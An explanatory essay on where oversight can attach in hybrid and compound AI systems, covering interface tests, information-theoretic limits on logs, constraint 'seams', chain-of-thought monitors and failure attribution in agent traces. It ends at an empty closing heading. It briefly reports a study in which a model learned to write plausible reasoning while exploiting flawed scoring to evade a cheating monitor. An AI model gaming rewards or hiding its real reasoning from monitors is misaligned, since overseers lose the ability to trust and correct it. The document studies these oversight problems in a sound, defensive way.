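# Where oversight can attach in interleaved and pipelined hybrid AI systems

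## What are pipelined and interleaved hybrid AI systems?

A hybrid AI system combines at least two of the following: learned networks, symbolic rules or programs, and search. A learned network is a large set of connections with numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network turns inputs into useful outputs, for example photographs of road signs into the labels "stop" and "speed limit". A symbolic rule is an explicit statement about named things. *Hybrid Neural Systems*, a 1999 survey by McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, gives the example of an alarm that goes on if the temperature is above 60 and rising, or above 70. Search means trying options systematically, as a chess program does when it works through possible moves and the replies to each. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is a hybrid that Scientific American describes as a neural network paired with a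 symbolic tree of allowable moves.

Engineers combine rules and neural networks because their weaknesses differ. The alarm rule is easy to read and check, but it covers only the cases its author wrote down, and a reading of 65 that is falling needs another rule. A network handles noisy or unfamiliar readings better, but its knowledge is spread across all its weights, and no single weight normally stands for a concept. In *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021) distinguish symbols from other data by whether a token designates something in the world and whether formal rules can combine it with other tokens. A person's name meets both conditions, but a photograph of the person doesn't, because it "is just itself".

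A component is a part of a hybrid system with its own inputs, outputs and internal state, and an interface is the point where information passes from one component to another. In a pipelined system, each component finishes its work before passing the result to the next. In an interleaved system, components call one another repeatedly during a single task. Many real systems combine the two, with an interleaved loop inside one stage of a pipeline.

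Oversight of such a system, by people or by software acting for them, involves monitoring, interpretability and intervention. Monitoring means watching the system in use to detect unwanted behaviour, such as a self-driving car that keeps braking on an empty road. Interpretability means working out what the system's internal states represent and how they produce its behaviour, such as which values inside the network stand for "pedestrian" and how they lead the car to brake. Intervention means blocking, changing or stopping a computation while it runs, for instance by holding back a command to accelerate. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to intervene, a layer of explicit rules called a shield that checks each proposed action and can restrict, repair or reject it. A penalty during training, by contrast,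 only encourages good behaviour.

In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) draw on earlier work to distinguish interpretability, which is how easily a person can understand a model's behaviour, from explanation, which is the capacity to justify its outputs. Van Bekkum and colleagues describe systems in which a symbolic reasoner takes a network's input and answer and constructs a justification that would connect them. They stress that this justification need not reflect what the network computed.

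### The coupling scale

The vocabulary for how components fit together is older than language models. Medsker (1994), in *Hybrid Neural Network and Expert Systems*, distinguished loose, tight and full integration between neural networks and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Loosely coupled parts communicate through shared files, while tightly coupled and fully integrated parts share memory. McGarry and colleagues objected that this covers only the degree of coupling and leaves out the layout of the modules, so they treat layout separately. Modules can work in sequence, with one preparing data for the next, or in parallel, possibly with feedback. McGarry and colleagues also offer their own coupling scale and roughly match its steps to Medsker's.

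In passive coupling, the simplest form, one module finishes its computation and writes the result to a file, which the next module reads. Data normally passes one way in a single batch, so the modules need no elaborate synchronisation. Typically, a neural network processes a stream of data and saves the activations of its output units, a list of numbers, for a rule-based program to read.

Active coupling replaces the file with shared memory. Information can flow back, and a module can change its operation in response to its effect on another module. The survey's example is an expert system by Tirri in which small networks are attached to some of the rules' conditions. When the ordinary inference engine cannot classify the data, the network for that condition does so, and the system stores the result as a new symbolic fact. If the fact later turns out to be wrong, the system can retrain the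 network immediately. Wermter (1997), in *Hybrid Approaches to Neural Network-based Language Processing*, noted that only one module runs at a time in a tightly coupled system, although its output can influence another module before that module has finished its overall job. Wermter and Sun (2000), in *Hybrid Neural Systems*, an overview with the same title as the 1999 survey, describe this kind of communication as faster but harder to control.

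Interleaving is at the top of the scale. Modules communicate through function calls, in which one piece of code invokes another partway through its own work, and a single task can involve a great many calls. Lees and colleagues built an interleaved system that forecasts ocean conditions. A case-based reasoner, which solves new problems by adapting old solutions, retrieves past situations similar to the current sensor readings. A network starts from its settings in an earlier forecast and learns from several retrieved cases at once. The system then adjusts the new forecast according to how accurate earlier ones were, compares it with real measurements, and either discards it or keeps it as a case for next time. SCREEN, a system for analysing spoken language, is also interleaved.

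According to McGarry and colleagues, an outside observer of a fully integrated system cannot tell the neural modules from the symbolic ones. Wermter explains that this is because all the modules have the same interface. This matters for oversight because the observer has no external sign of whether a given answer came from a rule, which someone could look up, or from a network. The modules still exist as separate pieces of software, and the 1999 survey itself maintains that they remain conceptually distinct. McGarry and colleagues were describing a design and did not test how much an observer with access to the messages could recover.

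### A bearing-fault analyser as a chain and as a loop

The simplest modular system in the 1999 survey looks for bearing faults in heavy rotating machinery such as large motors and fans. Sensors supply raw vibration data, which contains far too many values to train a network on them all, so a preprocessing module uses simple heuristics to pick out the most important parameters. A neural network then uses these parameters to classify the fault. The designers chose a network for this step because several faults show the same symptoms. Finally, a rule-based module interprets the network's output, adds details of the fault and any trend over time, and produces a report with diagnostic advice.

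With *P* for the preprocessing, *N* for the network, *R* for the rules and *x* for the vibration data, the whole system is

report = *R*(*N*(*P*(*x*)))

Each module must finish before the next one starts, and later modules send nothing back to earlier ones. McGarry and colleagues report that the system performed well with two different kinds of network and led to several large projects, but they give no error rates.

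They classify the analyser under passive coupling, but they also write that function calls connect its modules, and they treat function calls as the mark of an interleaved system. This may be a slip, but a function call can run once, in a fixed order, just as a file can be passed on once. Whether a system is pipelined or interleaved therefore depends on the order of the work, not on how its modules are connected.

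Engineers could also connect the same parts in a loop, although the survey contains no such version. In a hypothetical example, the network returns a score of 0.46 for a damaged outer ring and 0.41 for a damaged inner ring. These scores are too close for the rules to produce a diagnosis, so the rule module calls the preprocessing module again and requests a different frequency band. The network classifies the new parameters, the rule module compares the result with the machine's fault history, and a third pass may follow. The loop stops when one fault is clearly ahead or after a fixed number of rounds.

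Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, write this kind of exchange as a pair of equations:

*z*(t+1) = *f*(*x*, *y*(t))  and  *y*(t+1) = *g*(*z*(t+1))

Here *f* is the network, *g* is the symbolic reasoner, *z* is the network's current reading of the input *x*, and *y* is the reasoner's current conclusion. The conclusion from round t goes back into the network in round t+1. The process ends when *y* barely changes between rounds or after a maximum number of rounds. Their example is a car's camera system that detects a stop sign in the middle of a motorway. The rules flag this as implausible, and the network evaluates the scene again.

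The two versions of the analyser leave different traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and states from one run. The chain always produces parameters, then scores, then a report. In the loop, the number and order of messages depend on the data, and the final diagnosis depends on every round before it.

### Kautz's six types and the recent surveys

Recent surveys mostly start from a different classification, which the computer scientist Henry Kautz presented in a 2020 lecture. He sorted neuro-symbolic systems, as combinations of neural networks and symbolic methods are now called, into six types. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of the bearing analyser's field, presents the types as running roughly from less integration to more, and Scaraggi and colleagues also read them as an ascending scale. In Kautz's notation, a component in square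 brackets is a subroutine of the one outside them. The last column below, which is not Kautz's, classifies each type by what passes between components while the system is in use.

| Kautz's type | How it works | Example | Exchange during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go into a network and symbols come out | A language model working on text | None: one network does everything |
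| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, where a search through Go moves calls a network | Interleaved |
| 3. Neuro \| Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols for a reasoner | NS-VQA, which answers questions about images | Pipelined, or interleaved if the reasoner sends feedback |
| 4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Rules generate or label a network's training data | A network that learns from worked algebra | None after training |
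| 5. Neuro_Symbolic | Designers build rules into a network's structure or training objective | Logic Tensor Networks | None after training |
| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic reasoner | A language model that calls a theorem prover | Interleaved if the calls repeat |

The lower half of the table shows that a system can be integrated without being interleaved. Types 4 and 5 rank high in Kautz's taxonomy, but after training only a network remains, with no second component to exchange anything with. One consequence, according to Marra and colleagues, is that people can inspect the symbolic component's reasoning while the system is in use if that component stays explicit, but not if designers build the rules into the training objective.

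The surveys also disagree about individual types. The predictive-maintenance review defines type 3 as a one-way conversion from pixels to symbols to conclusions, while Bougzime and colleagues define it as an iterative loop. Scaraggi and colleagues repeat Kautz's view that nobody had yet built a type 6 system. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (2025), which uses a later version of the scheme with eight categories, puts language models that call formal reasoning tools in this category, which would make type 6 systems fairly common.

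Bougzime and colleagues regroup the types as sequential, nested, cooperative and compiled, and propose a fifth group, fibring, in which a symbolic layer keeps several networks consistent. *Unifying Ontology Construction and Semantic Alignment for Deterministic Enterprise Reasoning at Scale* (2026) has the classification closest to the scales of the 1990s. It runs from pipelines, through tightly integrated components, to models that engineers can train as a single mathematical function.

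Other authors have moved away from coupling as the main criterion. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts systems by the task they perform. Schmid's *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* (2026) excludes modular systems from its new taxonomy, on the grounds that modularity is now a universal design principle for complex AI. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways of coupling a language model with rules, and groups them by questions such as what passes between the two and which one controls the other. Several of the thirteen are loops, which the authors say box-and-arrow diagrams represent poorly, because an arrow can point backwards but cannot show the limit on retries or the order of the steps. These differences support Scaraggi and colleagues' view that the field has no universally accepted taxonomy.

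### Three properties that vary separately

Phrases such as "tightly coupled" tend to conflate how often components exchange information, whether anyone can read what they exchange, and whether engineers trained the components together. A designer can set each of these independently, which is easy to check in the bearing analyser.

The original analyser makes each handover once and the loop version makes it several times, but both can pass the same kinds of messages: selected parameters, fault scores and a diagnosis.

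Readability depends on what the messages contain. An engineer can understand a score next to the name of a fault. If the network instead saved the activations of one of its inner layers, and a second network turned those into the report, the system would pass the file on just as rarely, but the file would now hold latent state, a vector of numbers with no built-in human-readable meaning. Passive coupling therefore doesn't guarantee a legible interface. An interface can also be legible when exchange is frequent. In the rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use, a language model may answer many requests in one conversation, and the system stores each answer as a dated record with the prompt, the model and the inputs.

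Only the network in the analyser was trained, first on data from a purpose-built test rig and later on real-world data. The modules around it apply rules. If engineers replaced the final rules with a second network and trained both networks to make the report accurate, the system would be jointly trained but would still run in a single pass. A network can also learn from the system's final output when the system includes a symbolic component. Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that this component must be differentiable, meaning smooth enough for calculus to trace how a small change in its input alters its output. They describe several methods that train a network on the results of an ordinary solver without changing the solver.

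## What makes an interface useful for oversight?

A system's place on a coupling scale doesn't settle whether anyone can oversee it, so an overseer has to look at each interface separately. Existing checklists cover part of what to look for. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges systems by verification (whether someone can prove that a rule holds), traceability (whether they can reconstruct the reasoning behind a decision) and correction (whether they can fix an error without retraining the whole system). *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) records, among other things, whether a constraint is a soft penalty, a hard filter or a certified guarantee. Neither list covers whether information can bypass the interface or whether a reviewer has time to read what crosses it. The six tests in this table include both.

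| Test | What it requires | How the bearing-fault analyser could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | An overseer can work out what the message means | The network passes on inner-layer activations instead of fault scores |
| No side path | Nothing important reaches later components by another route | The preprocessing module also sends a raw reading straight to the rules |
| Drives what follows | Later components act on the content of the message | The rules diagnose from the machine's age and never use the scores |
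| Readable in time | An overseer can read the message before its effects are final | The loop runs a thousand rounds before anyone opens the log |
| Editable | Someone can correct the message, and the correction takes effect | The scores go into a log that no component reads back |
| Stable meaning | The message means the same after engineers replace a component | A retrained network gives 0.8 to bearings that the old one would have given 0.5 |

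Interfaces often pass some of these tests and fail others. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) audited 63 public artifacts connected with AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. Traces were far easier to inspect than the points where a system stops for a check or the means of recovering from a mistake. The audit covers only what outsiders can see, so it may miss controls that developers don't publish. But if users have only a trace, they have to find and prove an error after the chance to stop it has passed.

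Overseers also need enough time to review what a system does. In older systems, they usually had one output to check, such as a risk score. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents produce intermediate actions, which can include silently editing or deleting files, faster than people can meaningfully review them.

The constructed justifications that van Bekkum and colleagues describe are readable but need not reflect what the network computed. Guo and colleagues see a similar problem with LIME and SHAP, two common methods that explain a network's answer by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour near that answer. The network never used the simpler model, so editing that model would not change the network's answer, even if it is a decent approximation. Chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires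 Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the step from computation to text and the step from text to monitor as separate, each with its own limits.

### What a complete record guarantees

Information theory gives a precise reason to care about side paths. The mutual information I(*X*;*Y*) measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*, on average. The usual unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose that an input *X* affects a decision *Y* only through a message *Z*. The data-processing inequality then holds:

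I(*X*;*Y*) ≤ I(*X*;*Z*)

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up the information that *Z* and *Y* together contain about *X*, depending on which one comes first:

I(*X*;*Z*) + I(*X*;*Y* | *Z*) = I(*X*;*Y*) + I(*X*;*Z* | *Y*)

The term I(*X*;*Y* | *Z*) is the information about *X* that the decision *Y* adds for someone who already has the message *Z*. If the message is the only route from *X* to *Y*, this term is zero. The remaining conditional term can't be negative, so the inequality follows. The zero matters to an overseer because it means that a full record of *Z* covers everything about *X* that reached *Y*.

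In the bearing-fault analyser, *X* is the vibration data, *Z* is the network's output and *Y* is the report. Real vibration data is too complicated to work through by hand, so suppose that all that matters in it is which of four equally likely conditions the bearing is in: healthy, damaged outer ring, damaged inner ring or damaged balls. Identifying the condition takes 2 bits. Suppose also that the network can't distinguish inner-ring damage from ball damage, so it outputs "healthy", "outer ring" or "inner ring or balls". That output contains 1.5 bits about the condition. The rules then convert it into a recommendation to either run the machine or replace the bearing, which leaves 0.81 bits in the report. No set of rules can recover the difference between inner-ring and ball damage from the network's output, and an engineer who keeps every output has all the evidence behind every report.

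In a variant with a side path, the preprocessing module also sends the rules one raw reading, the strength of the vibration at a frequency typical of damaged balls. The report can then name the exact fault. It contains 2 bits about the condition, while the network's output still contains 1.5, so the inequality fails. The log shows "inner ring or balls" followed by a report that names the balls, and nothing in the log explains the difference. Recording the extra reading as well fixes this, because the network's output and the reading together form the only route to the report, so the inequality applies to the pair.

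Side paths don't always leave such a visible mismatch. Suppose the extra reading shows only whether the bearing is healthy or damaged, and the rules use that reading alone. The report contains 0.81 bits, which is below 1.5, and the network's output predicts it perfectly. But if an engineer changes that output from "outer ring" to "healthy", the report stays the same. The log is good enough for monitoring but useless for intervention. An engineer can discover this by changing the message and checking whether the report changes.

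Memory can be a side path too. The rule module that McGarry and colleagues describe can also analyse trends, which requires earlier results as well as today's. Someone who records only today's scores will miss part of what went into the report.

### Complete but unreadable

The inequality limits how much information a message can contain but doesn't determine how readable it is. If the network sent 7, 2 and 9 instead of its three labels, the message would still contain 1.5 bits about the bearing, but only someone with the key could use them. A file of inner-layer activations may contain far more than 1.5 bits and be even harder to understand.

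Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, distinguish how much information a model's chain of thought contains from how well a monitor can read it. In their setup, the prompt *X* shapes the reasoning text *Z*, and the prompt and reasoning together shape the output. The direct route from prompt to output is a side path, so the guarantee from the bearing analyser doesn't carry over to chain of thought.

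Their question is how much the reasoning text helps a monitor to detect some attribute *A* of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. Let δ be the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading the reasoning in addition to the prompt. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(*A*;*Z* | *X*))

If the reasoning contains no information about the attribute beyond what is in the prompt, reading it doesn't help the monitor. The upper limit on the monitor's gain is loose, since as little as 0.02 units of information allow a gain of up to 20 percentage points. The paper also proves that reasoning can affect the output without helping the monitor. For instance, it might determine how a program names its variables but contain no clue about whether the program cheats.

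Real monitors fall short of the ideal one for two reasons. A monitor with an information gap wrongly predicts which output will follow from the reasoning. A monitor that makes an elicitation error misjudges whether a given output has the attribute. For example, a mechanic who can't decode the abbreviations in a fault report has an information gap, while one who can read them but is wrong about which faults are dangerous makes an elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning.

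Readability therefore depends on the reader. If a model uses a private code, the best reader is a copy of the same model, because its information gap is zero by construction. This solution is slightly uncomfortable because it relies on a copy of the model under suspicion.

A person can read every line of a model's fluent reasoning without learning where its answer came from. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 7B, on hard mathematics problems with flawed scoring that gave any negative answer the same score as the correct one. Another model monitored the reasoning for signs of cheating. Qwen was rewarded for satisfying both the scoring and the monitor, and it learned to write genuine-looking mathematics and then give an answer that exploited the flaw.

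### Why one message from a loop is hard to judge

In the chain version of the bearing analyser, an engineer can check the network's scores against the input data. In the loop version, the scores also depend on the rule module's requests, which depend on earlier scores.

Suppose that after a near-tie the rule module sends the network a request to check again for inner-ring damage, and the score for that fault rises from 0.41 to 0.55. The new frequency band may have held better evidence. Or the request itself may have raised the score, because in the kind of loop that Bougzime and colleagues describe, the network takes the reasoner's conclusion as an input. The message is 0.55 in both cases, so to tell them apart an overseer needs to know what the network had stored from earlier rounds and which hypothesis the rule module was testing.

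Recording the whole exchange, in both directions, solves part of the problem. The data-processing inequality applies to the full transcript if the rule module gets no vibration data by another route and its starting memory is unrelated to that data. The machine's fault history violates the second condition, because a bearing that had a worn outer ring last month probably still has one. So the overseer also needs a copy of the rule module's starting memory. Even then, the overseer can explain the report but not why the network raised its score, because that depends on the network's internal state.

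The same difficulty appears in systems made of several AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, points out that the planning and back-and-forth behind a decision are spread across several agents' working texts and handoffs, so no single log contains the full chain of reasoning. A reviewer may be able to read each agent's log easily and still struggle to work out what the whole system did.

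### Symbolic seams

Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose building the checks into the interface itself. Their term for this is a symbolic seam, a checkpoint between two components that enforces a contract. They define it as a mapping:

φ : T_in × C(v) → T_out × Status × Trace

The seam receives version *v* of a set of constraints and a message of a declared type, T_in. It outputs a message of a declared type, a status, and a decision trace that contains the version number and the evidence.

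The declared type between the bearing analyser's network and its rules could be a list of named faults, each with a score from 0 to 1. Version 3 of the constraints might require the top score to exceed the second by at least 0.10 before the rules can issue a diagnosis. With scores of 0.46 and 0.41, the seam would withhold the diagnosis and record "version 3, lead 0.05, failed". The type can also include statistical properties. For example, about 80% of bearings that score 0.8 for a fault should have it. A retrained network whose scores had drifted would fail this check, so a seam can protect the meaning of a message when engineers replace a component. It is less clear whether meanings survive when engineers train the components together.

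Schuler and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an office assistant that starts workflows under a company's approval rules. If a model learned the rules in training, changing one may require retraining. If the rules are spread across prompts, staff can edit them but have no contract to test the prompts against. With a seam, engineers issue a new version of the constraints, rerun the seam's tests, and roll back if something breaks.

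Part of this idea was already in use in the 1990s, when SCREEN's modules shared one message format. McGarry and colleagues wrote that this let the system represent its networks' information symbolically. The 2026 proposal adds the versioned constraints and the trace. It is a design argument and research agenda, and it includes no experiment.

Schuler and colleagues themselves list trace fidelity as an open problem. Engineers need to keep a trace faithful to the actual decision process as models, constraints and components change, and this is harder for some parts of a trace than others. "Lead 0.05, failed" is trustworthy because the seam did that subtraction itself. If the network attached a reason, such as "strong vibration at the outer-ring frequency", the seam could check that the reason had the right format, but not that the network had used it. A seam also can't detect a side path that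 runs around it, so engineers have to make sure that every crossing between modules has a seam, as the design requires.

### Correctly typed and wrong

Some evidence suggests that contracts improve a system's accuracy. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps a language model use software tools. A mix of small fine-tuned models and ordinary code splits a request into tasks, puts them in order, checks their prerequisites and matches each task to a tool. Every step has a contract that its output must meet. For example, any name a model extracts must appear in the source text. If an output violates its contract, the system retries, uses a fallback or halts. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks, with two different models writing the final response.

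| Configuration | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| Same steps, no contracts, prerequisite checks or recovery | 39.1 | 66.4 |
| Full system | 77.7 | 82.4 |

With gpt-oss-120b, splitting the work into unchecked steps was much worse than not splitting it, because errors passed undetected from one step to the next. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiment removed contracts, prerequisite checks and recovery together, so it can't show how much the contracts contributed.

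Bhat and colleagues acknowledge two gaps that matter more for oversight than the accuracy figures do. First, an output can satisfy its contract and still be wrong, and they haven't measured how often that happens. Second, the language model that writes the final response receives the checked trace only as background text, so it may use some parts and discard others.

An interface's contract can be met even when the answer is wrong, as a Danish chatbot shows. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype based on an 11-page Covid-19 guideline for people who had been in close contact with an infected person. The prototype represents the guideline as a graph of activities and the constraints between them, such as which must come first and which become obligatory. A rule engine executes the graph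 and determines which questions are open. The citizen can pick a listed answer or type freely. For typed answers, a language component receives the text, the current question and the other open questions with their permitted values, and returns a value. Software checks that the value has the right type and passes it to the engine, which updates the list of open questions.

In the sample conversation, the chatbot asks "Do you live with the infected?" and the citizen types "No way, it is my neighbor". The language component correctly returns "No". If it had returned "Yes", the type check would still have passed, because "Yes" is also a permitted value. The engine would then have correctly applied the rules for people who live with an infected person, and given the citizen the wrong advice. Chalkidis and colleagues call this interpretation step the main remaining risk. Their engine can't skip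 an obligation or reach a conclusion that the rules forbid, but it also can't reject a value that is correctly typed and wrongly inferred. The language component returns no confidence score, so the software can't filter out doubtful readings.

This interface does well on most of the six tests. Anyone can read "Yes", the engine acts on it, and the citizen's wording has no other route to the engine. The data-processing inequality therefore holds, and the log of values is a complete record of what the engine received. But the "Yes" is a mistake, and to notice that, someone needs to see what the citizen typed as well as the logged value.

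The prototype does display both. Below each typed answer, the citizen sees how the software interpreted it, next to a pencil icon for correcting it. If the language component also infers answers to other open questions, the chatbot asks the citizen to confirm them before they reach the engine. The answer to the current question goes to the engine without confirmation, so the citizen has to spot any error and click the pencil, which works only while the rules still allow a new answer to that question. Chalkidis and colleagues haven't yet tested how often misreadings occur or how often people catch them, but they plan to, using synthetic cases that case workers have reviewed.

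### Four surfaces for overseeing AI models

Contracts need an interface that somebody designed. Many current AI systems consist largely of one language model, and their overseers have to work with whatever evidence it produces. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, examined this evidence in May 2026. For its report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts, a literature review and their own analysis. The Institute's summary page, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four "oversight surfaces":

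- internal activations, the numbers inside the model as it computes
- chain of thought
- external actions, meaning what the system does to the world outside it
- communication between agents

External actions and communication between agents take place at interfaces, while internal activations are inside a component. Everything a network computes passes through its activations, so no computation bypasses a full recording of them. But as with the scrambled labels, a complete record can still be hard to read, and activations are the hardest of the four to read. According to Taylor, who summarised the report for other researchers, developers are starting to use simple probes in some products. A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations. More ambitious methods aren't ready for broad safety-critical use.

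Chain of thought is currently the most informative signal for monitoring, in the report's assessment, though it is under significant pressure. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight and works best when the harm is obvious from the action itself. Agents currently communicate and store memories in text. If developers switch to vectors, engineers could still record every message, but people could no longer read them directly.

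The experts disagreed about whether such hidden forms of reasoning will take over, and whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm if they did. The report lists more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and forecasts, largely from expert judgement, that its current foundations are likely to erode unless developers intervene. Taylor also wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods tend to fail together. Chain of thought and messages between agents are both text written by language models, so a training change that makes one misleading could easily affect the other.

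## Do the logs of a compound AI system show where it went wrong?

Many products built around a language model have other parts too, so engineers can already record what passes between the parts. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, call such a product a compound AI system, one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components". The components may be several calls to one model, external tools, or retrievers, which look up documents. The category is broader than hybrid systems, since it also includes a program that asks the same model one question 32 times and returns the most common answer. Colleagues of Zaharia and Khattab at the software company Databricks found that 60% of applications built on language models used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds documents and a model uses them to write an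 answer.

Zaharia and colleagues expected compound AI systems to be easier to control than a model on its own, since developers can filter a model's outputs or check its facts automatically, but harder to monitor. Developers can track a spam filter with a single success rate, but an agent that does the same job may take three steps for one message and twelve for the next, so they need to track every step and its intermediate output. The article left open how to debug these traces efficiently.

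### What a trace contains

Many developers record traces in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trace as a hierarchy of spans, each covering one unit of activity such as a model call or a tool call. In a RAG system, the retriever's span might hold the query, the documents it returned and the time it took. The model's span might hold the prompt, the answer and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The format does not record whether any of this was correct. Engineers also choose which activities get a span, and a handover without one goes unrecorded.

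A trace usually records only what happens inside the system. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had experts find the mistakes in logs of failed tasks, many of which involved web browsing. The experts had to open the websites themselves to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The logs record what each agent wrote at each step, but not which earlier results the step relied on. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) want future collections to include those dependencies. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides a fuller record of 380 runs, 220 of which failed, and working versions of the systems that produced them.

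### Eleven days of passing health checks

Engineers can have complete logs and still not notice a failure. At a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, described a RAG system whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. It ran for 11 days before anyone noticed, and every component passed its health checks throughout. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of returned items that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of correct items that the system returns:

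F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The cause was a rebuild of the document index, which changed how the system normalised its embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text. The retriever converts the user's question into a vector *q* and compares it with the stored vector *d* of each document. A common measure of similarity is the dot product:

*q*·*d* = |*q*| |*d*| cos θ

The angle θ between the vectors reflects how close the two texts are in meaning, while the lengths |*q*| and |*d*| may have little to do with relevance. Normalising scales every vector to length 1, so only the angle counts.

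Paul and Nandy don't specify how the normalisation changed, but a simple example shows how such a change can disrupt retrieval. Suppose a relevant document has a cosine of 0.9 with the question, an irrelevant one has a cosine of 0.4, and the retriever passes on everything that scores above 0.7. With normalised vectors, only the relevant document passes. If the rebuild skips normalisation for the documents, and their vectors have lengths 2 and 5, the scores become 1.8 and 2.0. Both documents then pass, and the irrelevant one ranks first.

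In the real system, the change shifted the distribution of similarity scores and gave the language model many irrelevant documents, which it used to write confident wrong answers. The dashboards tracked response times and error rates, and neither changed much when the retriever promptly returned the wrong documents. The *rag failure mode checklist* in the documentation for LlamaIndex, a popular RAG framework, warns of a similar mismatch, in which the index and the queries use different embedding models.

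The evidence was in the data crossing the interface. The simplified version's score of 2.0 is impossible for a cosine, so a range check would fail on the first question after the rebuild, although a check that each score is a number would pass. For the real system, engineers could have compared the scores from before and after the rebuild.

Paul and Nandy also analysed 150 incident reports from open-source projects and companies, and planted faults in a system with six components. Typed interfaces reduced failures at boundaries by 92%, and validators that check the meaning of messages caught 81% of silent degradation between components. Their conclusion that compound systems fail at the boundaries between components and not within them is too strong, because one of the five categories in their taxonomy is generation failures. Their narrower finding, that mismatches between components caused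 the largest share of silent degradation, fits the retrieval case well.

### From the kind of failure to the step

Once someone knows that a system has failed, its trace may help them work out how. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks for building teams of language-model agents, using more than 200 tasks and six expert annotators. They developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 traces into 14 failure modes, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

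One failure mode is inadequate checking of outputs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chain of agents estimating a probability, in which the later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Even if the handovers in a chain are easy to inspect, there may be no component that does so.

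MAST classifies failures, but an engineer who wants to repair a system also needs to know where the failure began. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to test this, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the target with a counterfactual. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The action is a decisive error if

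*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the answer. Three annotators identified these errors by judgement and discussion, without rerunning the systems. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first-round labels.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when given the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when given one step at a time. In the shorter runs, it found the right step about 13% of the time when given the whole log, compared with 19% for guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

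Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When in October 2026. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
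| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The scores for long runs are all multiples of about 3.57 points, which implies a test set of 28 runs. Opus 4.8 therefore found the step in just one more run than Opus 5. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which found the decisive step in 45% to 50% of 126 short runs.

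### Is the log or the reader at fault?

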